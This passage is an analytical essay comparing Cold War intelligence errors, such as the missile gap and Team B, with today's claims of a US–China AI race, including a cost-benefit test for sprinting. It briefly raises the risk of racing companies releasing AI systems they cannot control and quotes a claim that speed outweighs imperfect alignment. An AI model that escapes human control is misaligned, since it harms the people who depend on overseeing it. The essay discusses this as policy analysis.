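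Chinese developers may not be aiming mainly at the best general model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on the industry and the government's priorities have led them to compete on other kinds of progress. If so, Americans may be repeating their mistake about the SS-6, when they assumed that the Soviets would deploy a working missile widely. But saying that China has no interest in the frontier would also be an assumption. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence, and a government can change its priorities faster than it can build chip factories.

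Sources with a stake in the answer are as common as they were in 1960, and most questions now have such sources on both sides. American companies can gain from either a frightening or a reassuring account of China, depending on whether they want subsidies, fewer rules or permission to sell chips there.

Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The leading Chinese AI companies, by contrast, have mostly described themselves as behind. Outsiders can check what they say about released models, but nobody has comparable evidence about the Chinese armed forces. The armed forces could gain from seeming stronger than they are, to deter the United States, or weaker, to avoid provoking it.

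US intelligence agencies took almost four years to correct their forecast of December 1957. Testers can now correct an exaggerated claim about a new open-weight model within weeks. But a mistaken forecast that China will lead in 2028 may go uncorrected until then, and secrecy could delay the correction further. Belfield emphasises that secrecy protected the belief in a missile gap. The agencies classified the 1961 estimate so highly that many people planning for a Soviet attack could not read it.

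It is too early to know whether AI spending will continue if the beliefs about China behind it prove mistaken. *Do We Have an AI Gap?* points out that by the time historians questioned the missile gap, the government had spent the money and the policies had taken hold. The AI case may differ because private companies build most of the data centres, mainly to serve customers and compete with one another, and would keep building many of them even if China stopped competing. The chips will also be out of date within several years, whereas the United States still keeps Minuteman missiles in silos it dug in the 1960s. But if concern about China keeps Congress from passing laws or leads companies to skip safety tests, the effects could last much longer than the chips.

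### What was different about missiles

AI developers learn from each other much faster than Cold War missile engineers could. Soviet engineers could not make an SS-6 by studying an American Atlas for a few months. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes several ways that knowledge spreads between AI developers. In 2017, Google published the design that modern language models depend on, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on models that Meta had given away, and Meta's engineers reportedly then analyzed DeepSeek's methods. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

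Releasing a successful product can also help competitors decide what to work on. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but its release showed that longer reasoning was worth pursuing. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster the leader moves, the sooner its rivals will catch up. Speeding up the Minuteman programme gave the Soviets a reason to build more missiles, but it did not help them do so.

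Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. The American lead in chips is partly protected in the same way. Models are easier to copy or steal, so a lead in them gives the United States less security than the same lead in missiles would have.

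Most people making the current claims also concede that the United States is ahead. In 1961 the government could answer claims of a missile gap by showing that the United States had more missiles, but showing an American lead in AI would resolve little of today's dispute.

AI also has no single unit that can be counted the way missile launchers were. Bauschard asks what it means to "lead in AI", including on which capabilities, by how much and for how long. These questions didn't arise for Soviet ICBMs in September 1961, because 10 to 25 launchers were clearly too few to destroy America's retaliatory forces. An army with a slightly worse AI model may still do better if it has more drones. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* argues that no single threshold gives a country a decisive advantage.

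This makes a false claim of an AI gap harder to refute. If tests show that Chinese models are behind, someone who expected China to win can point to robots, electricity or factories instead. Those may be good points, but they are new claims and need their own evidence. False reassurance is also harder to refute for the same reason, since someone who wants to play down Chinese progress can always find a test on which Chinese models do badly.

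### Other forecasts of a rival's weapons

Belfield's other main example is the German bomb. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and the refugees who urged Roosevelt to act had good reason to fear what Hitler would do with it. But in 1942 the Germans decided against a large bomb programme. Their physicists expected it to take three or four years, which they thought was too late for the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. According to Ellsberg, he was the only scientist who resigned for that reason.

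Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to start work on the atomic bomb in 1942, given what they knew. In their view, the mistake was that nearly everyone carried on after the original reason had disappeared. The missile gap followed the same sequence, except that the intelligence agencies had weaker grounds for their initial estimates.

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet bomb, expecting it too late. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years. In July 1949 the CIA put the most probable date at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at mid-1950. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, after an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

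The historian David Holloway estimates that spies in the Manhattan Project saved the Soviets a year or two. Without them, the first Soviet atomic test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before the CIA's estimate of mid-1953, so espionage explains only part of the error. The CIA knew little about Soviet uranium supplies or how hard Stalin was pushing. It lacked evidence in 1949 much as it did in 1957, but in 1949 it underestimated the Soviets instead of overestimating them.

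Albert Wohlstetter, whose 1959 article had lent credibility to the missile gap, showed in 1974 that US forecasts continued to underestimate Soviet forces for years after 1961. He compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, taken from the Defense Secretary's annual statements, with what the Soviets later deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice. In 42 cases even the top of the range was too low. Assumptions about Soviet intentions were again partly to blame. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that the Soviets had decided they had lost the quantitative race and were not trying to compete. In the year to October 1967, they increased their ICBM launchers from about 340 to 720.

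Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because their errors were not independent. Officials who wrongly believe for several years that a rival does not want to catch up will make the same mistake in every annual forecast. His count also began in 1962, just after the largest overestimate, and it included missiles and bombers but not defences, where American analysts had exaggerated Soviet progress in the 1960s.

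His articles helped prompt an experiment in 1976, when George Bush, the Director of Central Intelligence, let panels of outside experts write their own assessments from the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet strategic aims and became known as Team B. Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither Report, advised it. Team B accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and of paying too much attention to hardware and too little to what they wanted. It concluded that the Soviets were seeking superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war.

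The criticism of the CIA's method was partly justified, since the same kind of assumption had misled McNamara in 1965. But Team B's own figures were far off. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and they had about 235. It also found no sign that the Soviets could detect submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that they might have deployed such a system anyway. Air Force Intelligence had reasoned the same way in 1961 about missile launchers that had not been found.

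| Forecast | Expected | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, early 1940s | A bomb, perhaps before the American one | No large programme after 1942 | Too high |
| Soviet bomb, July 1949 | Most likely mid-1953 | August 1949 | Too low |
| Soviet long-range bombers, 1956 | 500 within four or five years | Fewer than 200 | Too high |
| Soviet ICBM launchers, February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961 | 4 | Too high |
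| Soviet ICBM launchers, 1965 | 514–582 in fiscal year 1968 | 720 by October 1967 | Too low |
| Soviet Backfire bombers, 1976 | 500 by early 1984 | About 235 | Too high |

### What a list of false alarms leaves out

Four of the six forecasts in the table were too high, but that does not mean American officials exaggerate two times out of three. Historians have written about these forecasts because they were badly wrong, and they rarely write about estimates that turned out roughly right.

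Choosing cases by how they ended is called selecting on the dependent variable. Suppose a writer lists every false alarm from the past century and finds ten. If officials raised 12 alarms in all, an alarm was nearly always wrong, but if they raised 100, it was usually right. The list is the same in both cases, so it cannot show how much to trust the next alarm. To find that out, a historian would have to define in advance what counts as an alarm, find all of them and check each one. A full account would also include the times when officials were calm, to see how often they missed a real threat.

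When a reader raised this, Belfield conceded that critics could fault his two main cases for being selected in this way. He said he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to measure how often such mistakes happen. He had also mentioned some cases where he thought intelligence may have been accurate, including the Soviet bomb and the British Dreadnought battleships of the early 1900s. When Ruhl asked whether misjudging a rival was the more common outcome, Belfield called it an open question. He suspected that officials overestimate rivals more often than they underestimate them, because they are afraid and because arms makers and armed forces benefit from fear.

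That is plausible, but interests can also lower an estimate. So can comfort, as it may have done in 1949, when Americans liked having the only atomic bomb. Belfield also describes the Soviets exaggerating an American threat. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, Soviet officials assumed that the Americans would cheat, and built the largest such programme in history. Chinese officials might likewise refuse to believe an American promise to slow down AI, even if the Americans kept it.

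When the evidence was thin, American forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The missile gap is therefore a good reason to ask for the evidence behind claims about what China has, but it does little to show that those claims are exaggerated.

### The cost of each mistake

Ruhl thought Belfield's essay relied too much on hindsight. He argued that when a country is very unsure about an enemy, its officials should weigh the possible outcomes, and that doubting the threat is not obviously the right response. The Manhattan Project scientists had to consider a world in which Hitler alone had the bomb, and even a modest chance of that could justify an enormous effort.

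Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, applies similar reasoning to China and thinks the stakes are higher than in the Cold War. He writes that the United States could always have closed a missile gap by building faster, but that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because better AI helps build better AI. He takes this argument from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells AI weapons.

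The contrast with the Cold War is overstated. People who feared the missile gap worried that for a few years the Soviets could destroy the American bombers on the ground, and that it would then be too late for America to catch up by building faster. But Thiessen is right that self-improving AI could make a lead more valuable, and simple arithmetic shows how.

Suppose that each country's AI improves at a speed that depends only on how good it already is, and that the follower reaches each stage three months after the leader. The follower then stays exactly three months behind however much both speed up, but the gap in ability widens as they accelerate. If the leader's ability doubles in six months, then in three, then in one and a half, and so on, the leader will be twice as able as the follower after nine months and nearly five times as able after eleven and a quarter.

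So Brose could be right that the follower never catches up, but the follower would still reach every level of ability three months after the leader. The lead would have permanent effects only if the leader used those months to stop the follower, for example by disabling its computers or weapons. Arbel and Tokson argue that this would mean a war of domination, and that politicians who talk about winning the race should say so openly. They also doubt that progress will accelerate so sharply, since improvement usually gets harder and AI still needs chips and electricity. They wrote in May 2026, and by September Amodei was reporting that AI progress had already sped up because AI was helping to build its successors. His report weakens their doubt about acceleration but not their point about copying.

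A military advantage might matter even without a war. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a gap in AI could threaten deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Arbel and Tokson reply that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might not disable them. If the fear is justified, it applies to a large American lead as well as a Chinese one.

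Some dangers do not depend on a gap. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* says that once models pass certain thresholds, Chinese copies become a concern even if they remain six to nine months behind. The September 1961 estimate similarly distinguished a successful first strike from a threat to some American cities.

Officials can compare the two kinds of mistake by asking how sure they need to be before they act. Let *p* be the chance that the gap is real, *B* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the response, which the country pays either way. The response is worthwhile when

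p × B > C, or p > C ÷ B

A measure that costs $5 million and would prevent $100 million of harm is justified if the chance of that harm is above 5 per cent, but a measure that costs $60 million needs a chance above 60 per cent. By this test, the fear of a missile gap justified keeping some bombers in the air much more easily than it justified building hundreds of extra Minuteman missiles.

For an AI race, *C* includes more than money, because companies that hurry may release systems they cannot control, and a rival may hurry in response. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, asserted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people want. If he is right, even a small chance of a Chinese lead could justify a sprint. If the risk of losing control is about as bad as the risk of losing to China, a sprint would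 be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead were very likely and the sprint would prevent it. People who agree on how far behind Chinese models are can still disagree about how these two risks compare.

A sprint also prevents less harm if Chinese companies can copy the results, and this lowers *B*, which counts only the harm that the response would avert. Arbel and Tokson's argument about leaks therefore matters to the decision even if China is a serious threat.

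Past underestimates did the United States less harm than one might expect, because it had a margin of safety. When the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in 1949, the Americans had well over 100. When the Soviets overtook them in ICBMs around 1970, American submarines could still retaliate after any attack. The surprise of 1949 did push President Truman towards the hydrogen bomb, so part of the harm from underestimating a rival came from the rushed reaction when the truth came out. A few months' lead in AI models might not give Americans as much time to recover from a mistake, though their much larger stock of chips might.
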